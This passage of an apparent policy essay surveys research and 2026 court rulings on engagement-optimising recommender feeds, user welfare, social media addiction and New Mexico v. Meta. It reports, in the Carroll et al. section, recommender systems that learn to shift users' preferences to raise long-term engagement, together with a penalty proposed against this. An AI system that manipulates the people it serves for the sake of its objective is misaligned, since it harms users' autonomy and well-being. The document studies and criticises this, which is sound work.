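Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it must be more moreish than the best one, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second difference requires no temptation. A plumber might stretch one good explanation of how to fix a dripping tap over several thin videos, and viewers would have to sit through them all. With p = 0, two videos at v̄ = 4 give a net benefit of 6, while five at v̄ = 2 give 5.

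If nothing on the service is very moreish and everything on it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to what is best for users. A law against optimising for engagement would therefore prohibit some services that treat their users well. To apply a narrower law, a regulator would need to know the approximate values of p, q and v̄ for the service, and these may differ between users.

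### Temptation and what else the user could be doing

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people pick and not how long they stay. In their model, each item has some enrichment, meaning its inherent value to the user, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score and rates it afterwards according to a feedback score:

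choice score = λ^C × enrichment + (1 − λ^C) × temptation

feedback score = λ^F × enrichment + (1 − λ^F) × temptation

The two weights lie between 0 and 1. The key assumption is that λ^F is larger than λ^C, because people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. A platform that knew both scores and both weights could then solve for enrichment:

enrichment = [(1 − λ^C) × feedback score − (1 − λ^F) × choice score] / (λ^F − λ^C)

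If the weights are equal, the denominator is zero and there is no solution. Ratings would then add no information beyond the clicks, however many ratings the platform collected. If the weights are nearly equal, small errors in the scores become large errors in the estimate.

Anwar and his co-authors tested a recommender based on this model, and it gave users more enrichment than the alternatives in every scenario they reported. But the tests can't show whether people rate more wisely than they choose, because the researchers assumed that they do. In the simulations, they typically set λ^F around 0.75 and λ^C around 0.25. In a test using MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings, they set λ^F to 1 and simulated the clicks because the data contained none.

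Their simulations also show that the best way to rank content depends on the user's alternatives. Someone whose alternative is online gambling will probably ignore an informative video about language models, but cat videos might keep her from gambling. When the alternatives, like gambling, were worse than the platform, recommenders that ranked by clicks or by temptation alone left users better off than those that ranked by ratings or by enrichment alone. The same cat videos harm a student who should be revising, and the best recommendation for him may be one dull enough that he goes back to studying.

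The gambler and the student could therefore see and click on the same videos, and the feed would be helping one and harming the other because of what each would have done otherwise. Anwar and colleagues assume that the platform can tell when a user has gone elsewhere, but not where, and that brief surveys can be used to estimate the average value of the alternatives. They think their model fits YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

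Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, face the same problem with recommendations for restaurants and outings. Nobody can observe what a person would have experienced without the recommendation, so they test their ideas on simulated travellers. A real platform could withhold recommendations from a random group and compare the averages, though Uğurel and Yabe expect ethical and commercial objections to doing this at scale. The averages still would not show whether any particular user was better off.

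### Preferences that the feed has changed

The models so far treat what the user really wants as fixed. The teenager with the diet videos is a harder case, because the feed may be changing what she wants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that standard engagement measures don't count such changes for or against a system. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged. Training for long-term engagement can reward such changes, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

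Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a new recommender will change users' preferences before it goes live. They train a model on past sessions to predict how preferences respond to what people see, then use it to simulate the same people using the new system. They then compare the predicted preferences with a baseline that the designers consider safe. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts".

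The comparison works by valuing what the user chose under the new recommender twice, once by her new preferences and once by the baseline ones. In the case of the diet videos, it amounts to asking whether the girl as she was in September would have wanted what she watches in December. If the two values are far apart, the system deserves a closer look. A designer can also add the baseline values to the goal that the system learns to maximise, which penalises it for changing people. Carroll and his co-authors tried this on simulated users:

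| Recommender | Value by the user's current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement scored highest on the usual measure, but the items its users ended up with had negative value by both baselines. The penalty largely corrected this. It also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the same kind of system without the penalty, a loss that Carroll and his co-authors describe as slight. These results come from a system that knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed. When it had to learn this from their behaviour, the penalised version still scored higher on the combined measure.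 The researchers had also designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's preferences, and they accept that this may not be true of every real service.

The main weakness is the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, every change looks suspicious, and a system trained on that measure alone would learn to prevent change. The measure would penalise the feed that helped Brown's journalist realise she was bisexual. A random feed allows some change, but it isn't neutral, because it favours whatever people upload most. Ideally, Carroll and his co-authors would compare users with people who could see everything on offer and decide for themselves how to change, but no such people exist. They acknowledge that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so their method will also penalise harmless changes.

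Sen's objection applies here too. The method infers people's preferences from their choices by assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices. If the girl paused on a video because she was worried about her body, the model may record the pause as a taste for such videos, and the baseline would then contain the same mistake.

### Surveys, buttons and return visits

One could reply that surveys, "not interested" buttons and records of who comes back supply what ordinary engagement data lacks.

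Surveys come closest to showing whether a user is being served or exploited, because they can include direct questions about how long people wanted to stay. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than ordinary use. They suggest using surveys mainly to find out when engagement is a trustworthy guide. If the changes that lengthen sessions tend to make people less satisfied, the company should give engagement less weight. They also warn against aiming only to minimise the time people regret, because an app could meet that goal by not being used at all. And a survey taken after the feed has changed someone's preferences will reflect the new preferences.

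Buttons rely on users who are willing to train their feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and whose system 1 decides for how long. Item a is tempting, while item b is better for her. By refusing a, she can steer the algorithm towards b, but she gives up what a would have been worth to her now. Let r(a) and r(b) be what the items are worth to her. If users who really do prefer a dominate the service, it pays her to refuse only if she looks far enough ahead:

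horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans. If b is worth 10 and a is worth 8, it must exceed five, and if a is worth 9, it must exceed ten. A less patient user keeps watching a, so the algorithm keeps recommending it.

A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier, because the user can signal her dislike without refusing everything tempting. Suppose she would spend twice as long on a as on b, and the effort of pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1. If the items are worth 10 and 8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button therefore adds information, but mainly from patient users. Someone who never presses it may be happy with the feed or may never think beyond the next video, so a company can't treat silence as approval. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which probably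 overstates what they know.

Even a deliberate signal may not reflect the user's own taste. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommender systems and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some users do this to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. The figure doesn't show how often they do it, but a like from such a user could mean "more people should see this" rather than "show me more".

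Return visits look more promising, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, uses the probability that people return as evidence of how much they benefit. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly assumes that people generally visit more often when they get more out of what they see. This works well in the example of the two apps, since people open the repair app on many evenings when they would not open the one with the shouting.

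It works because system 2 decides when to open the app and correctly predicts what will happen. But a notification or a video shared by a friend can bring people back on impulse. People can also mispredict how much they will watch. Suppose the shouting videos have a value of 2 instead of 4. A visit then has a net benefit of (2 × 1) − (4 × 1) = −2, so a user who knew this would stay away. But if she believes she will watch only one unwanted video, she expects a benefit of (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) = 1 and opens the app. If she makes the same mistake every evening, the company will count her as a loyal user. Habit could have a similar effect, but Kleinberg and his co-authors leave it out of their model.

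The diet-video feed could pass all these checks and look the same as the repair app. The girl might say she had wanted to watch every video, keep watching after each pause, never press "not interested" and come back the next day after school.

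## What do experiments find when they compare engagement with what users want?

A platform's records may not show whether people wanted what they watched, so some researchers have asked people to rate what a feed picked for them, and others have paid people to use it less. Most find a gap between engagement and what people say they want, but its size depends a good deal on how the researchers asked.

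### What Twitter's ranking added

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

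Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. But users approved of the tweets it picked only slightly more than those in a newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Users approved of the political tweets it picked less than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

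The tweets selected by the ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, since people presumably return to what makes them feel good. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier.

This is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people want to read about politics. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, since people may dislike a political tweet simply because someone from the other party wrote it. The study covers only ten tweets per feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the newest-first feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

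### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a different feed, keeping the ten tweets each person liked best out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few polite tweets from the other side to include, since each person had rated only about twenty tweets and half of those were picked for engagement.

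Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders for actual and ideal preferences. They showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each one. They trained models on the answers, then gave each of 6,488 new participants one article. One group got the article the models predicted they would most actually want to read, another got the one they would ideally want to read, and a control group got a random one. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

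| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A platform's lawyer could cite the first two rows, and a regulator could cite the next two. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the other model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the scandal article more but had a higher opinion of the finance tips. Some may have been saying what they felt they should, though they also said they would pay about 19% more for the service that recommended articles like the finance tips. Nobody actually had to pay, and nobody used the service for more than one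 article.

Both personalised recommendations beat the control, a random article, on every measure, including whether people felt better off. So even recommending what people were drawn to served them better than not personalising.

More recent tests let people describe or build the feed they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, which were less like the engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds were. Unlike in the Twitter simulation, the participants said they wanted politically diverse news, and their feeds still contained a similar amount of it. But people may choose worthier news when arranging a feed for a researcher than when relaxing at home.

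*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested a new feed based on interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and were neutral 23% of the time. When people instead specified their wishes by hand in a structured format, they showed no significant preference for the resulting feed. A company could offer this kind of manual control, find that it made little difference, and conclude that its users were happy with what they had.

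### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

People can approve of every item in a feed and still think they have had too much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied total use. Like other economists, they define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance.

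In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. The group cut down by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The payment alone could explain that drop, so the test of habit was whether it lasted after the payments stopped. In the next three weeks, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes less.

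To measure self-control, the researchers gave a separately randomised group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't lift a limit immediately. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Without any reward for doing so, 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

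This is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, because someone who thought every minute on Instagram was well spent would have no reason to pay for a lock on it. The main reservation is that the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

The experiment's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is an estimate from a model rather than a direct measurement. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and the model adds the long-run effect of habit. If people use an app less today, they want it less tomorrow, so they use it less again. The reduction eventually reaches 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of participants' initial use. The calculation assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate. Most of the alternative assumptions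 the researchers tried gave a larger figure. The total also includes time in web browsers, which people use for other things besides social media.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, shows that participants varied widely around the average. According to the model, self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

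People who were paid to use the apps less scored slightly higher on an index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. Participants reduced their use for only a few weeks, so the benefits could be larger over years.

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse costs people $4.62 each over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. If these estimates are roughly right, people use social media too much but are still much better off with it.

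### Wishing the app away for everyone

That conclusion depends on how one measures a platform's value. Researchers usually ask what someone would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, described in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked about everyone leaving together. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later pick an amount at random and make the offer only to those whose answers implied that they would accept it.

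| Four weeks without the app | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The researchers also ask the other participants on campus to leave, and some do | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student who would want $55 to give up TikTok alone may pay to have it shut down for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wanted an app shut down but kept using it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Students who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more. As a check, the researchers also asked about Maps, which has no social side, and only 5% preferred a world without it.

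The share of users in the trap is uncertain. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app when the offer was a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33% said yes when researchers asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the share was lower for the shutdown (46%) than for the question about a world without the app (57%). People may reasonably want a month's break with their classmates without wanting the much larger change of a world without the app, or the reverse. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than their parents do.

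More importantly for a law on recommendation, the trap need not come from the recommender. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarises the same researchers' surveys about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex, whose products don't rank anything. Of the people who had bought these brands for themselves, 44% would prefer a world without them. A social network that showed only the newest posts from friends could trap people in the same way, perhaps more so, because those are the posts they fear missing. Bursztyn and colleagues want regulators to restrict features that increase this fear, but their experiment removed whole apps and did not test individual features.

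### Gains from personalised ranking

There is also experimental evidence that personalisation helps people, the best of it from shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and co-authors, reports a large randomised experiment at the online retailer Wayfair. Some customers saw products in an order tailored to them, while others saw the bestsellers first. Those with the tailored order searched and bought more.

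More searching and buying is just another form of engagement, so Donnelly and co-authors built a model of how people search and used it to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay for it. They also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings and found that its algorithm gave some weight to profit. The tailored rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and co-authors suggest that a retailer has a reason to treat its customers well if it wants them to come back.

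As Uğurel and Yabe note, the gains were uneven. Some could also disappear if sellers noticed that the ranking was sending them keener customers and raised their prices. It isn't clear how far the result applies to a social feed, because someone buying a sofa has to pay and will usually think first, whereas the next video is free and may start by itself.

Netflix is closer to a feed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million users among about 7,000 films and series. It estimates that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. In an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix recommended different categories, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead matched the results well.

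Zielnicki and colleagues, several of whom work for Netflix, also asked why someone who gets a recommendation is more likely to watch that title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference arises because the person was more likely to watch it anyway. Another 42% comes from matching recommendations to the people who respond to them most, and only 7% from the effect that any recommendation would have on anyone. This fits the view that a recommender mainly helps people find things they like, but doesn't prove it, because a system that had learned which viewers struggle to resist a true-crime series at midnight would also score well on matching. The researchers decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

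### Habit, heavy use and the word "addiction"

By the economists' definition, a person can be addicted to an app without suffering any particular harm. Clinicians require more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón lists tolerance, withdrawal and negative consequences as the elements of addiction. A woman who scrolls in bed every night has a habit, but she may be addicted in the clinical sense if she needs more and more of it, feels irritable on a night without it and is too tired to work the next day.

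Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes social media addiction. The DSM-5 does recognise gambling disorder, so it doesn't require an addiction to involve a drug. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, describes the dispute in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an article critical of lawsuits against the platforms. Some researchers think that loss of control, symptoms like withdrawal and continued use despite harm are enough for a diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence for real dependency relies on self-reports, and that many heavy users function well unless they already had other problems.

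Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. She thinks that calling average use an addiction shifts attention from the product's design to diagnosing individuals, and weakens the case for holding companies responsible.

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media vary widely. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* puts the figure at about 24% of users. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults about Instagram and found that 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% met the criteria. That 2% is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be two or three times as high, though still far below 18%.

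Findings about addiction depend heavily on the questionnaire. A common one, the Bergen scale, asks about six supposed symptoms of addiction, each scored from 1 to 5. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a version in which a total of 24 counts as addictive behaviour, so someone who answers 4 to every question meets the threshold without being assessed by a clinician.

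People use the word "addiction" even more loosely when describing themselves. One student in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* called herself addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged. In a second study, Anderson and Wood had some of 824 people reflect on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use. This group felt less in control of their use and guiltier about it than those who only answered the questions. A survey that brings up addiction first may therefore cause some of the distress it measures. This is less of a problem for the limit experiment, because its main results come from what people did with their phones.

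This does not mean the problem is negligible. Anderson and Wood's participants had an average age of 44, and Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist who commented on the research, wants someone to repeat it with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón says that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Clinicians have no agreed way to count such cases because there is no diagnosis for them.

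Most heavy use probably falls somewhere between addiction and free choice. *Media mastery and digital devices* points out that people can use media habitually without consciously intending to and without being dependent on it. Allcott and colleagues note that a habit can even be useful, since it may reflect what people have learned to get out of a service. Time spent also doesn't show whether use is harmful. According to *Connected but at Risk*, an hour spent talking to close friends may do a teenager good, while an hour of browsing strangers' posts may leave her lonelier. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* reports that TikTok has argued in Brussels for the law to use the term "persuasive design", because the company says the science of digital addiction is unsettled and screen time is a poor proxy for harm. The objection to counting hours is fair, but a law could define addictive design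 by its effect on people's self-control and leave the diagnosis of addiction to doctors.

### From an average to one feature or one person

In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use. They want more research on this distinction to inform policy and litigation.

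None of the experiments above applies that test to a single feature. The limits covered whole apps, the students were bargaining over the existence of whole platforms, and the Twitter audit compared one complete ranking with another. A regulator can cite the experiments for the general claim that time on a service overstates how much of it people want, but they don't show whether autoplay accounts for any of the 48 minutes. The data are also from 2020, before short videos had spread to most of the large apps.

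A platform could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could ask a random sample of users in the morning whether they want autoplay that night and how long they mean to watch, follow their choices about autoplay, and compare their actual viewing time with what they intended. People who are still watching after midnight might well have said no to autoplay that morning. If most users said yes, the platform would have a good answer to its critics.

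Even then, an average could mislead. Suppose autoplay adds an average of six minutes a day per user. It might add six minutes for everyone, or an hour for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. The first effect hardly seems large enough to justify a law, but the wide spread in the limit experiment makes the second plausible. Allcott and colleagues conclude that optional tools may address the problem better than uniform restrictions. Such tools do little for people who don't realise they need them, and participants in the control group repeatedly underestimated their own future use, though only by about 4%.

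The largest gap in this evidence is on children, because the Twitter audit, the limit experiment and the campus experiment all excluded anyone under 18. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among participants under 30, and they suspect that teenagers have more trouble with self-control but may also get more out of social media. Applying these findings to the fifteen-year-old with the diet videos is guesswork. Even a good experiment on girls her age would show only the likely effect on a group, and she might be one of the many who weren't affected or one of the few who were affected badly. Such evidence is therefore more useful under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which concerns average effects, than in a lawsuit where one teenager has to prove how a feed affected her.

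## How have courts and regulators drawn the line under broad standards?

In 2026, the European Commission and courts in New Mexico and Los Angeles all had to judge products designed to hold people's attention. They applied different tests without settling on a definition of manipulation, so a company could pass one test and fail another with the same feed. A New Mexico jury considered whether Meta had misled teenagers about the risks of Facebook and Instagram, and a judge then considered whether the two platforms were a public nuisance. In Los Angeles, jurors had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had harmed one young woman. The Commission is examining whether TikTok took the risks of its product seriously enough.

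### What the New Mexico jury counted

New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that state investigators had created a profile for an invented 13-year-old, and adults almost immediately flooded it with messages and solicitations. Torrez accused Meta of enabling such exploitation, misleading the public about safety and designing its apps to addict young users. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The State therefore targeted Meta's own design choices and statements, as the New Mexico Department of Justice explains in *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

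The court split the case in two. From February to March 2026, a jury heard the claims under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive and "unconscionable" trade practices. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records how the jurors had to count violations. They had to decide how many people under 18 in the state used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They answered 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for each:

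75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

The jury counted 75,000 people, rather than counting each false statement or late night. That number is about 38% of Instagram's roughly 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The comparison is rough because the jury's figure could include Facebook users and people who have since grown up. The judgment doesn't show how the jurors reached their figure, and it is hard to see what evidence could have settled it. They had to judge what a fourteen-year-old would have done after reading an honest warning, and many would presumably have joined anyway. Shortly before the verdict, Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors thought the penalties could total billions.

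By this measure, a company could keep the same feed and avoid the penalty by describing its risks honestly. This was Klenk's worry about defining manipulation as hidden influence.

### The polluting factory

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the rest of the case without a jury in May and ruled on 6 August. The State now argued that Meta had created a public nuisance. New Mexico's nuisance statute covers knowingly doing "anything affecting any number of citizens" without lawful authority, if it injures public health, safety, morals or welfare or interferes with public rights. The older judge-made version covers any unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Both standards are very broad. Earlier nuisance cases in the state concerned a dance hall whose customers left litter, a horse corral that attracted flies, and a man who practised medicine without the necessary skill.

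Meta's lawyers compared the platforms to a factory that pollutes the air, and argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the damage, but may not close the factory or obstruct what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it as a test against Meta. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

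On this view, engagement itself is ordinary production. Biedscheid wrote that Meta's platforms are valuable to many New Mexicans, who use them to keep in touch with family and to find customers for small businesses. Teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms, but his concern was "whether that use is problematic" rather than the hours of use. He looked at whether it worsens bullying and fighting, keeps teenagers from sleeping or listening in class, or exposes them to predators. School staff had testified that Instagram gave them more trouble than other services.

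The comparison helps less in deciding which recommendations are acceptable. An inspector can measure a factory's smoke at the chimney because it is separate from the product, but the same video in a feed may be harmless to one teenager and harmful to another. Biedscheid wrote that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms is to optimise engagement, "including" in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. The word "including" leaves open how much of the optimisation is harmful, and he did not say what mix of watch time, likes and survey answers would have been lawful.

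### How the judge found harm

Biedscheid relied partly on an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Ward had analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and reviewed the medical literature. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies don't definitively show that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole.

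Ward's estimate calls for some caution because it covers social media in general and adjusts only for other influences recorded in the survey. Unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more, and such a survey cannot easily separate this from phones making them unhappy. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to cut down for several weeks, they found no statistically significant change in depression or anxiety, though teenagers might react differently and over a longer time. Biedscheid added that he would have expected harm even without the percentages. He considered more anxiety, depression and lost sleep a "highly probable result" of features that measure popularity and encourage use at all hours.

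Biedscheid also did not require Meta to be the only cause. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, conduct can be a cause if it is a "significant link" to the harm, even when it combines with other causes. Poverty, abuse and rival apps therefore didn't excuse Meta. He also applied a rule from injury law that someone who hurts an unusually fragile person is liable for all the damage, even if a stronger person would have been hurt less.

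The nuisance statute requires knowledge, and much of the evidence for that came from Meta's own documents. Witnesses described an internal report showing Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation contained a diagram with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another to "Less Time Spent". A 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use" reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, while 7.4% were on the app at hours likely to cut into sleep.

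This evidence avoids the problem of intent, because it is enough that the company knew what its features were doing to many teenagers and kept running them.

### What he changed and what he left alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, on top of the jury's $375 million. Of that $567 million, $420 million goes to treatment, $90 million to screening, and $57 million to education, referrals and administration. The State had asked for $953 million, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*. One of the State's experts had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer programme would treat harm that doesn't exist yet. He reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

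The changes to the product were also narrower than the State wanted:

| | What the State requested in April | What the judge ordered for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | None during school and sleep hours | None from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm on weekdays in term time, except messages from connections and urgent alerts |
| Monthly use | At most 90 hours | At most 90 hours across Facebook and Instagram |
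| Autoplay and infinite scroll | A ban, at least during school and sleep hours | No change |
| Recommendation algorithm | Optimise for "integrity" instead of engagement | No change |
| Oversight | An independent monitor for at least five years | No monitor, but Meta must report to the court twice a year |

Meta must also hide the number of likes on posts from under-18s unless a parent agrees to show it.

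Biedscheid left autoplay and infinite scroll alone even though he found that, together with notifications and like counts, they make a product that many teenagers find "irresistibly compelling" to start using and very difficult to stop. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how people see other users' posts, so he thought an order to change them might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Notifications and like counts are less closely tied to that content. He also worried about changing features that the whole industry uses when Meta was the only company in court. Teenagers might leave Meta for a rival with the same features and be no better off.

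Judge Biedscheid had warned of this at the end of the May hearings, when he said he was not "a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one" and asked both sides for less "maximalist" proposals (Prokop, *Judge asks New Mexico, Meta to be 'pragmatic' as bench trial ends*, 2026). The terms were still changing in June, when Meta complained that the State had added new arguments after the trial. The State replied that any changes to its terms followed the judge's guidance (MLex, *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case*, 2026). Biedscheid then largely adopted Meta's proposals on addictive features.

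Meta therefore has to pay for harm to which autoplay contributed, but may keep autoplay. Nathaniel Lubin, who testified as an expert for the State, sees a tension here. He notes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026) that Biedscheid argued forcefully that the law on content was no obstacle to the nuisance claim, yet declined to restrict features such as autoplay. The two positions can be reconciled, since making a company pay for the effects of a design is different from dictating a new one. But a company still cannot determine from the judgment whether its own autoplay is lawful.

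Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimise its recommendation algorithm for well-being or education, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. Biedscheid called the State's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He objected to the independent monitor on similar grounds. A factory monitor usually checks known pollutants against set limits, he wrote, but the State's monitor would also have chosen what to check for and what the limits were.

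The judge applied this broad standard but refused to write another one into an order. A court can punish a company that disobeys its order, so the company needs to know what the order requires. Meta had made this argument itself, calling many of the State's proposed terms "hopelessly vague or ambiguous", according to MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*.

Under the order, the fifteen-year-old with the diet videos would mainly get information, and the feed could keep learning from her pauses. If she had just joined Instagram, she would see one screen a day for thirty days. Some of these screens would explain how a feed can draw people into a "rabbit hole" and how to reset the feed.

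### Where the 90 hours came from

The monthly cap of 90 hours is the most precise limit in the judgment, and Biedscheid gave no reason for the number. It came from the State, whose court documents included it before the hearings began (Prokop, 2026, *Meta says it could withdraw Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*). *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*, on the commentary site Pixel Envy, calls the restriction "curious".

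Ninety hours a month is three hours a day. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media, which was part of the evidence, cites a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. The State may have taken its figure from the advisory, but Biedscheid quoted the advisory several times without linking it to the cap.

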